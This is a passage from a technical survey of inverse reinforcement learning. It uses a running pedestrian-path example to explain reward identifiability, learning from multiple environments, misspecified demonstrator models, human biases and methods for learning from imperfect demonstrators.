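Whether observing behaviour in two environments resolves this ambiguity depends on how different the environments are. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives Cao and colleagues' "value-distinguishing" condition, which requires that no two non-constant potentials, one for each environment, change the reward in the same way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains why this is needed: if two potentials do change the reward in the same way, the shaped reward fits the behaviour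 in both environments as well as the original does.

The condition can fail, as it does on the chessboard from the discussion of AIRL, where a bonus for white squares has no effect on behaviour. Moving the walls or changing the discount factor does not help reveal the bonus as long as every step still changes colour.

This remedy avoids the limits in the transfer results for rewards of the form R(s, a), because those results assume demonstrations from a single environment. It helps less when the reward also depends on the outcome. In the crowd example, only the pair (1, 1) averages 1 at both 50/50 and 60/40, so two sets of odds are enough to rule out (100, −98). But an action with ten possible outcomes would need at least ten sets of odds.

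With pedestrians, the difficulty is keeping the reward the same while the environment changes. People in two cities may have different preferences, and combining their demonstrations would then give a reward that describes neither group. Filming one station before and after builders move a barrier is safer, since many of the same commuters will walk through both layouts. Varying the discount factor is harder, because researchers can't control how much weight commuters give to future rewards.

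### Assuming a simpler reward

A researcher with only one environment can instead restrict the form of the reward. If the reward cannot depend on the outcome, redistribution on its own is no longer possible. The restriction still leaves one free number per state, as Cao and colleagues' formula shows, since it already assumes such a reward. The average of the shaping term, γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s), becomes part of R(s, a), and like the advantage in AIRL it depends on where each action led in the original environment.

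Making the reward depend only on the present state is more effective. The formula must then give the same R(s) for every action, so for any two actions a and b,

α ln [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = γ [Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − Σ T(s′ | s, b) v(s′)]

In a deterministic grid, if people step left about 2.7 times as often as right, the left cell's value is α/γ higher than the right cell's. Chaining such comparisons gives the values of all linked cells up to a constant, and the reward can be computed from those values. This is the reasoning behind AIRL's state-only reward, and is why Fu and colleagues needed their condition on linked states.

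Changes in the discount factor require a different restriction. Skalse and Abate point out that if the reward is non-zero for only one transition, such as stepping through a particular exit, no two candidate rewards differ by shaping. This removes the ambiguity that made those changes a problem.

Such restrictions help only if the true reward satisfies them. For example, a pedestrian who wants to reach an exit while avoiding strangers cares about more than one transition. A less rigid option is to assume that simple rewards are more likely. Skalse and Abate note that if the true reward probably belongs to some set of simple rewards, and the algorithm searches that set, then any guarantee for that set holds with high probability.

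Using a short list of features also keeps the reward simple. A reward that weighs only length and close passes can't include a separate potential for every cell. But a badly chosen feature can bring the ambiguity back. Suppose a designer adds a feature for progress, measured as the reduction in distance to the goal at each step. Without discounting, the total progress is the same on every path from a given start to the goal. The feature is therefore a shaping term, and recordings of people who reach their goal can't determine its weight.

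Shehab and colleagues apply the idea to rewards that change over time. This makes the ambiguity worse, since every time step adds a free number for each state. A 20-step walk on the grid of 3,600 cells has 72,000 of them. They consider two kinds of simplicity. The first is that the reward changes as rarely as possible. Their algorithm for this case works backwards from the last step, extending each interval for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour in it before starting a new one. They prove that it finds, with a reasonable amount of computation, the smallest possible number of changes. The second is that the rewards at all times combine a small number of features, which the method also has to find.

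In grid experiments, these assumptions produced rewards that were easier to interpret and transferred better than those from existing methods. They might suit the pedestrian who turns back from a closed café, since one change of goal explains the whole walk. However, the algorithm needs the probability of each action at each time step and places the change at a particular step. Modelling a crowd whose members change their minds at different times would require letting the timing vary.

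### Choosing what to observe next

If demonstrations are hard to collect, it makes sense to gather them where they will resolve the most uncertainty. Villin and colleagues let a program choose the dynamics under which the expert gives each batch of demonstrations. Their method is meant for environments that are easy to change, such as a driving simulator with adjustable road conditions.

The method assumes a reward that is linear in known features and an expert who follows the maximum-entropy model with a known level of noise. It measures the information in an environment by how much the optimal policy there changes when each combination of weights changes slightly. If the policy does not change at all, no number of demonstrations from that environment can determine that combination. For instance, a scene where every path has the same number of close passes provides no information about w₂.

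The program first visits each environment in turn, because it needs a rough estimate of the reward to identify the most informative ones. It then repeatedly chooses the environment that would add the most new information. Villin and colleagues prove that after n rounds the largest loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, however many environments there are. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

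The guarantee extends to environments outside the set, but with an added error that more data cannot remove. This error comes from combinations of weights that matter in the new environment but don't affect behaviour in any of the available ones. Active selection therefore makes the best use of the available environments, but someone still has to provide environments where those combinations affect behaviour. For pedestrians, this could mean having volunteers walk through a hall with movable barriers.

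Other active methods keep the environment fixed and choose where the demonstrator starts. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the obvious rule of choosing starting points where the expert's actions are hardest to predict can fail completely. In one test grid, a corner square is a jail that the agent can never leave. Every action there is equally good, so a Boltzmann-rational expert acts at random, and a learner following the rule can keep requesting demonstrations from the jail without learning anything.

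PAC-EIG is based on how good the robot's current policy is. For each state and action, it tracks whether the policy's choice is at least as good as that action, slightly worse, or worse by more than a set tolerance. It then requests the demonstration expected to give the most information about these labels. It is the first active method with a proven guarantee for noisy experts. With high probability, the final policy loses no more than a chosen amount.

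This guarantee covers only the environment where the demonstrations take place, so it does not change the transfer results. The method can also stop before the reward is clear, because once the robot has learned that passing a group on the left is better than on the right, it does not need to learn by how much. That would suit the delivery robot in a fixed station. For people such as the architect, who want the reward itself, Bajgar and colleagues offer a separate rule, Reward-EIG.

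### Planning with every reward that fits

When the robot has to act without further data or another trustworthy assumption, the researcher can work with the feasible set, which contains every reward that explains the behaviour under the chosen demonstrator model. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing methods by how they use this set to choose a policy.

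In the three-path example where everyone takes path B, the feasible set consists of the ratios from 1 to 2. The table shows how much a robot loses by taking each path in the new scene, in metres of walking.

| Robot's choice | Loss if the ratio is 1 | Loss if the ratio is 2 | Average loss over ratios from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Detour | 1 | 0 | 0.17 |

Many methods pick any reward in the set and plan with it. Lazzati and Metelli call these "best-case" methods, because they work well only if that reward is close to the true one. A worst-case method minimises the largest possible loss. Here it would choose the detour. If the robot may act at random, it would choose the detour two times out of three, which limits the expected loss to 0.67 whatever the ratio. Worst-case methods can be too cautious, and they are generally hard to compute in larger problems. An average-case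 method also picks the detour here. It can do so by planning once with the average reward, for the same reason that Ramachandran and Amir's best policy is optimal for the posterior's average reward.

The average depends on how the researcher weights the rewards, and even equal weighting can give different results depending on whether w₁ or w₂ is fixed. The table fixes w₁ at 1 and treats all values of w₂ from 1 to 2 as equally likely. One could just as well fix w₂ at 1 and treat all values of w₁ from 0.5 to 1 as equally likely. The ratios cover the same range, but the average w₁ is now 0.75, both paths have an average penalty of 10.5, and the robot has no reason to prefer the detour.

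Lazzati and Metelli find a similar problem in the usual uniform prior, under which every reward between −1 and 1 is equally likely in each state and action. This prior makes some policies more likely than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. They construct priors without this bias and derive a formula for the centroid. This is the average reward over a bounded part of the feasible set, since rewards in the full set can be arbitrarily large. A program can estimate the centroid from recorded demonstrations alone and then plan with it like any other reward.

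None of this contradicts the transfer results. Averaging limits how much the decision depends on an arbitrary choice of reward, but the feasible set still contains rewards that would make the centroid's policy a bad choice. Averaging is a sensible compromise for a robot that must set off today, but the architect would still know only that the ratio is between 1 and 2.

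## When demonstrations are noisy or the demonstrator is modelled wrongly

The weights fitted to the three-path example depend on the assumption that people choose paths as the maximum-entropy model describes. Real people do not follow any such formula exactly. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to observable differences between data from people and data generated with the standard demonstrator models. This mismatch between the assumed model and real behaviour is called misspecification. Some kinds do almost no harm while others reverse the conclusion, and the share of demonstrations affected does not reliably predict which will happen.

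### Same preferences, different errors

Suppose the fitted weights are the walkers' true preferences, so that they would walk up to 1.64 metres further to avoid a close pass, and 79% of people would take the detour in the new scene. Each row of the table shows the result of introducing one error and refitting the weights without accounting for it.

| What goes wrong | Recorded on A / B / C (%) | Fitted value of a close pass (m) | Predicted detour share | Real detour share |
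|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 / 50 / 30 | 1.64 | 79% | 79% |
| The tracker swaps A and B 10% of the time | 23 / 47 / 30 | 1.61 | 73% | 79% |
| 20% of walkers choose at random | 23 / 47 / 31 | 1.63 | 74% | 73% |
| 25% don't notice the group and take A | 40 / 37.5 / 22.5 | 0.86 | 35% | 59% |
| Half don't know that path C exists | 24 / 61 / 15 | 1.40 | 61% | 79% |
| Path C has shade, which the model omits | 10 / 26 / 64 | distance has no weight | 94% | 79% |

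Random choice makes the three shares more equal, which shrinks both weights by about a fifth and leaves their ratio almost unchanged. The forecast stays accurate because the same people will presumably choose at random in the new scene too. The sensor error in the second row changes the ratio about as little, but it makes the forecast slightly wrong because the tracker's mistakes are not part of anyone's behaviour.

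The walkers who miss the group all err in the same direction, and the model counts them as people who saw it and didn't mind. This changes the forecast from a large majority taking the detour to a clear majority not taking it. The forecast is wrong, since 59% would take the detour even if a quarter of people also failed to notice the new group. Filming 10,000 walkers instead of 100 would only make the observer more confident in the wrong forecast.

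In the last row, everyone values the shade on path C at one metre of walking. Path C is also the longest, so the fitted penalty for distance absorbs the effect of the shade and falls to exactly zero. An unrecorded reason distorts the estimate little if it varies independently from person to person and path to path, like a passing wish to look in a shop window, but shade draws everyone to the same path.

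### When a crowd wants different things

In another invented crowd, half the walkers are commuters and half are visitors, and the two groups have different preferences.

| Group | A | B | C | w₁ (per metre) | w₂ (per close pass) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuters | 31 | 16 | 3 | 1.01 | 0.35 |
| Visitors | 3 | 13 | 34 | 0.50 | 1.97 |
| Everyone | 34 | 29 | 37 | −0.40 | −0.56 |

Both groups dislike distance and close passes, yet the pooled weights imply that people enjoy both, because the compromise path B is less popular in the combined crowd than either extreme. The pooled model still predicts that 48% of people will take the detour in the new scene, close to the 51% that the separate models predict when combined. Someone who checked only that forecast would have no reason to suspect the weights.

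If nobody has labelled the groups, a program can try to find them. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that alternates between two steps. It estimates the probability that each path came from each group, then updates every group's weights by maximum-entropy IRL, counting each path in proportion to that probability. It also looks for states that are forbidden to everyone. One test, on a 6 × 6 grid, mixed ten paths from a simulated walker who prefers grass with ten from one who prefers rocks. The method separated the two sets of preferences and identified water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary cells as forbidden because neither walker had gone there.

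This approach needs several choices from each person. In the three-path example, each person chooses once, so the recordings provide only two independent shares, but a two-group model has five unknowns to estimate (four weights and a group size).

### How much error the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate worked out which errors each demonstrator model can tolerate, assuming unlimited data. Their stricter standard requires the inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. The Boltzmann model meets this standard only if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, though β may differ from the assumed value. Similarly, the maximum-causal-entropy model tolerates only a wrong value of α.

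A crowd in which 20% choose at random does not fit the Boltzmann model with any β, so it fails this standard, though by a margin so small that few designers would care about it. Always taking C is slightly better than taking B 43% of the time and A otherwise under the true weights, but slightly worse under the fitted weights.

A weaker standard requires only that the inferred and true rewards have the same optimal policies. The Boltzmann model meets it if the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. This condition applies to the table above because the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models are the same for a single choice. Path B is best under the true weights and is still the most common path when 20% of walkers choose at random. When 25% miss the group, path A becomes the most common, and the fitted reward makes A optimal.

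A model that assumes an optimal demonstrator treats every recorded action as a best action, so it cannot discount any action as a mistake.

None of the three models can guarantee the right optimal policies if the researcher gets the dynamics or the discount factor wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that, however small the error in either one, the inferred reward can be at a STARC distance of about 0.5 from the true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 2023, Skalse and Abate had thought that nearly correct values would presumably give similar policies. For the discount factor, the 2024 result again requires only that actions affect what happens next. The cause is the same as in the transfer results. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely, so a researcher is unlikely to choose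 exactly the right value.

A small error in the observed policy can also lead to a very different inferred reward. Suppose 34 walkers take A, 33 take B and 33 take C. The fitted weights are −0.03 per metre and −0.06 per close pass, so these people appear to like both. If one walker on A had taken B and another had taken C, the weights would be 0.06 and 0.12, and the same people would appear to dislike both. Skalse and Abate prove that every demonstrator model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward has this weakness. Requiring the reward to have a certain overall size doesn't help, because shaping terms can make up nearly all of that size.

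These are worst cases, and the original crowd is far from indifferent. Moving two of its walkers in the same way changes the value of a close pass only from 1.64 to 1.68 metres. The theorems show that a nearly correct model is not enough by itself, but they don't establish how often the inference goes badly wrong. Hong and colleagues studied sensitivity to misspecification in 2022, but Skalse and Abate object that Hong's group compared rewards number by number and assumed that a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true.

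### Simulated biases

To find out how much damage particular biases do, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known rewards. Each simulated person plans with a version of Bellman's equation in which one part is altered. An optimist, for example, replaces the true dynamics with

T_ω(s′ | s, a) ∝ T(s′ | s, a) × exp(ω [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)])

A person with a positive ω overestimates the chance of good outcomes, and one with a negative ω underestimates it. Other versions of the person look only a few steps ahead, exaggerate losses or overestimate their control over random events.

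The first tests used 20 random MDPs with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. The program computed the exact posterior over these rewards, so approximation error could not explain a poor result. When it treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational, the posterior was sometimes worse than the prior, so the program would have done better to ignore the behaviour.

For example, a short-sighted agent in a grid world may walk to a nearby reward because a larger one is beyond its planning horizon. An observer who assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational will infer that the distant reward is not much larger than the nearby one, and so will underestimate it.

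The model of the bias doesn't have to be exact. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength still gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Even mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for another was better than ignoring short-sightedness. The same is true of the walkers who miss the group. When 25% of them miss it, an observer who assumes 10% do values a close pass at 1.30 metres, and one who assumes 35% do values it at 1.80 metres. Both are much closer to the true value of 1.64 metres than the 0.86 metres an observer gets by assuming everyone saw the group.

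Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more than a rational one if the observer models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all of them, so the observer learned almost nothing about which reward the driver had. A driver who planned three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if the reward put enough weight on speed. This driver's behaviour carried about as much information as the answer to one yes-or-no question.

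This is encouraging for research on biases but of limited use to someone with recordings from a station, because real people have several biases at once and the simulated people had only one each.

### Options that people never considered

A person may also choose sensibly from fewer options than the observer assumes. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging is the only one they notice. A robot that thinks the shopper compared the expensive packet with the cheap one concludes that they like flashy packaging and paying more. Similarly, the walkers who don't know about path C seem to dislike its extra distance, but they never had the chance to choose it.

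Freedman and colleagues simulated a person choosing the best path from one set of options and a robot interpreting that choice as if it came from another set, using four 20 × 20 grids containing lava. The median loss was zero for every kind of mismatch tested, so a wrong list of options often leaves the robot's final decision unchanged. They also prove that the average loss is zero when the person would pick the same path from either set and swapping the robot's set with the person's gives an equally likely case.

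The worst losses occurred when the two sets only partly overlapped and the person's set lacked the best path. In extreme cases, the person's choice looks like the worst possible one for their true reward, so the robot infers roughly the opposite reward.

A realistic misunderstanding can also make the learned reward inaccurate. In another grid, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as people might if they think a task has to end there. The best path avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person demonstrated a long path through lava instead, and the robot learned a very inaccurate reward. For pedestrians, this suggests checking which routes people can see from where they decide, since a map of the station includes routes they don't know about.

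### Learning the bias from data

Researchers can model each known bias. Skalse and Abate cite work on attitudes to risk and on hyperbolic discounting, where a person's discount rate falls as the delay grows. But people have many biases, and these can occur together.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) describes an attempt to learn the bias instead. The method trains a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planning, turning rewards into behaviour with the same mistakes. This sometimes recovered the reward better than assuming the wrong bias, but replacing an exact planner with a trainable network introduced errors much larger than the gain. The paper recommends a middle ground between learning everything from data and building in known biases.

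The result is from 2019, and better networks might reduce those errors. A more basic obstacle is that the method has to learn the demonstrator's bias from data, and recorded behaviour shows the combined effect of the reward and the bias.

### Can simplicity separate reward from irrationality?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to separate a person's preferences from their biases. They model a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer knows only the resulting policy π = p(R).

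Without assumptions about the planner, every reward fits, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π. The usual way to deal with too many explanations is to prefer the simplest, which is the principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Applied to pedestrians, the simplest pairs include these:

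- walkers have no preferences and take the recorded paths by reflex;
- walkers value each recorded step for its own sake and never look ahead;
- walkers hate each recorded step and always choose what they hate most.

Any explanation has to reproduce the policy, so it cannot be much shorter than a description of the policy. These three explanations add almost nothing to that description. A realistic explanation is longer because it has to specify both what people want and how their attention and planning fall short.

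A different problem remains even if these odd explanations are set aside. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of any reward before using it, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The opposite reward therefore explains the behaviour perfectly, and this explanation needs only two extra minus signs. The Boltzmann model has the same symmetry, because exp(βR) = exp((−β)(−R)). The 100 walkers might prefer long detours and close passes but consistently act against that preference.

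Filming more places cannot rule out this explanation, because both pairs predict the same behaviour everywhere. This ambiguity is therefore worse than the one from shaping, which demonstrations in several environments can reduce. It doesn't affect a delivery robot that only imitates people, but a robot that tried to give people what they want could do the exact opposite of what they want.

The argument's one weakness is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their conclusion holds for any "reasonable" language, but computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Even so, choosing a language because it gives the right answer would build the missing assumption into the language.

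### How much has to be assumed

The argument rules out inferring rewards from behaviour and simplicity alone, but it doesn't show that the extra assumptions must be elaborate. In the Boltzmann model, requiring β to be positive is enough to rule out the opposite reward, because people then choose better options more often than worse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions can work, and call them normative because behaviour alone cannot establish them. They also note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

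A positive β does not determine the reward values, though. In the earlier crowd, 40% were recorded on A, 37.5% on B and 22.5% on C. If the observer knows that some people failed to notice the group but not how many, any proportion of such people from zero to just under 40% fits these shares perfectly. The value of a close pass could then be anywhere from 0.86 to almost 2 metres.

Other evidence can narrow this range. If video showed that 25 of the 40 walkers on path A were looking at their phones, the observer could fit the weights to the other 75 people and get 1.64 metres again. This works if the phone users are exactly the people who missed the group, and if they would otherwise have chosen like everyone else. Both assumptions are easier to check than a general theory of human irrationality.

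Skalse and Abate also suggest combining IRL with other sources of data. For instance, a researcher could ask pedestrians which of two paths they would prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, because answering a question is also behaviour and the researcher has to assume how it relates to preferences. However, people who answer a question about a group have at least noticed the group. Modest assumptions and a second source of data may well be enough for an architect who needs one ratio in one kind of building, but they would be a weak basis for a machine that had to work out everything a person values.

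### Ranking and weighting demonstrations

If some demonstrations are better than others, a ranking can show which way to improve. T-REX learns from demonstrations that someone has ranked. D-REX produces its own ranking by adding increasing amounts of noise to a cloned policy, on the assumption that more noise makes the behaviour worse. In methods of this type, the probability that path y₁ ranks above path y₂ is

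exp(R(y₁)) / [exp(R(y₁)) + exp(R(y₂))]

Training adjusts the reward to make the given rankings likely. Suppose an operator steers a robot past a group on three runs of equal length. The runs include six, four and two close passes, and the operator ranks them in that order from worst to best. A reward that penalises close passes explains this ranking. A robot that maximises this reward will try to make no close passes, even though the operator made at least two on every run.

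Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, note two limits of these ranking methods. The theory behind the methods gives conditions for doing better than the demonstrators, but not for recovering the rewards that make the best policy optimal. Ranking requires some demonstrators to be clearly better than others, so it does not apply to demonstrators who are equally good at different tasks. The methods also need the rankings themselves, which recordings of strangers do not include.

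Another approach gives each demonstrator k a separate noise parameter βₖ, estimated from the data or set in advance. People with a low βₖ have little influence on the estimated reward. This suits a mixture of skilled and clumsy robot operators, whose errors are partly random. It would make the estimate worse for a group that includes walkers who habitually look at their phones. They would take path A every morning, so the method would treat them as the most reliable demonstrators.

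Kim and colleagues raise the related objection that fitting rewards by maximum likelihood tends to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, whether or not it is a good idea.

### Limiting how bad each demonstrator can be

The method that Kim and colleagues proposed in May 2026 does not model the noise at all. For each demonstrator, the researcher declares a limit εₖ on how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. Every reward r must then satisfy

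(best achievable total under r) − (demonstrator k's total under r) ≤ εₖ

The method keeps the rewards that satisfy this condition for all demonstrators. This is the feasible set again, with room for mistakes.

The three-path example shows how two poor demonstrators can identify a good path. One person takes A and another takes C, and the researcher declares that each choice is worse than the best path by at most the equivalent of 0.7 metres. With w₁ = 1, the person on A implies

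(10 + 2w₂) − (11 + w₂) ≤ 0.7, so w₂ ≤ 1.7

and the person on C implies

13 − (11 + w₂) ≤ 0.7, so w₂ ≥ 1.3

Path B is the best choice for every ratio between 1.3 and 1.7, although neither person took it.

Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the feasible set, and give conditions under which it shrinks. They also prove that the reward can be recovered if some mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour comes close to the best behaviour. A second result shows that recovery is possible even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal, provided the demonstrators are varied enough and their declared limits are nearly exact. They construct datasets on which their method finds the right rewards, while a maximum-entropy method with separate noise levels and a ranking method both remain wrong by a fixed amount. These datasets show that the older methods can fail, but don't show how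 often they do. The new method also did better than the baselines in experiments on a grid and on fine-tuning language models.

The result depends on the declared limits. If the true ratio is 1.64, taking A is worse than taking B by 0.64 metres. A researcher who declares a limit of 0.5 for the person on A gets a range of 1.3 to 1.5, which excludes the true ratio, and nothing in the result reveals the error. If the limit for the person on C were also too tight, at 0.3, no ratio would satisfy both conditions, and the researcher would at least know something was wrong. Generous limits are safer but leave more rewards in the set, including constant ones that explain nothing, so the method needs another rule to choose among them.

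### Inferring what people believe

The walkers who miss the group have ordinary preferences but a false belief. A model that included beliefs could represent them correctly, but it would have many more unknowns to infer. Rawat and Rust count these unknowns when a person's beliefs about the dynamics can differ from reality. A grid of 3,600 cells with five moves has about 65 million, while the policy provides only 14,400 numbers to infer them from. Most researchers avoid the problem by assuming that people's beliefs are correct. Methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without a model of the dynamics, implicitly make the same assumption.

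The problem becomes manageable when the reward is known. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players, who can be assumed to want to win. The researchers fixed the reward at 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing, and placed some restrictions on the form of the beliefs. This let them infer how each server thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning. They concluded that distorted beliefs explain why the players serve suboptimally.

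Another line of work assumes that attention takes effort. In these models, a person first decides how closely to look at the situation, then acts on what they have seen. Hoiles and colleagues used such a model in 2020 to study comments on YouTube, inferring both people's rewards and how much effort attention took them. Applied to a station, the model could account for a commuter who dislikes close passes but finds it too much effort to look up.

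Rawat and Rust say there is still little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on telling whether they choose badly because they cannot optimise or because they hold false beliefs. With pedestrians, a researcher could help separate beliefs from preferences by putting up a sign that warns of the group ahead, without changing the paths. If far fewer people then took path A, many of the earlier walkers probably hadn't known about the group, so the fact that they passed close to it was poor evidence that they didn't mind doing so.
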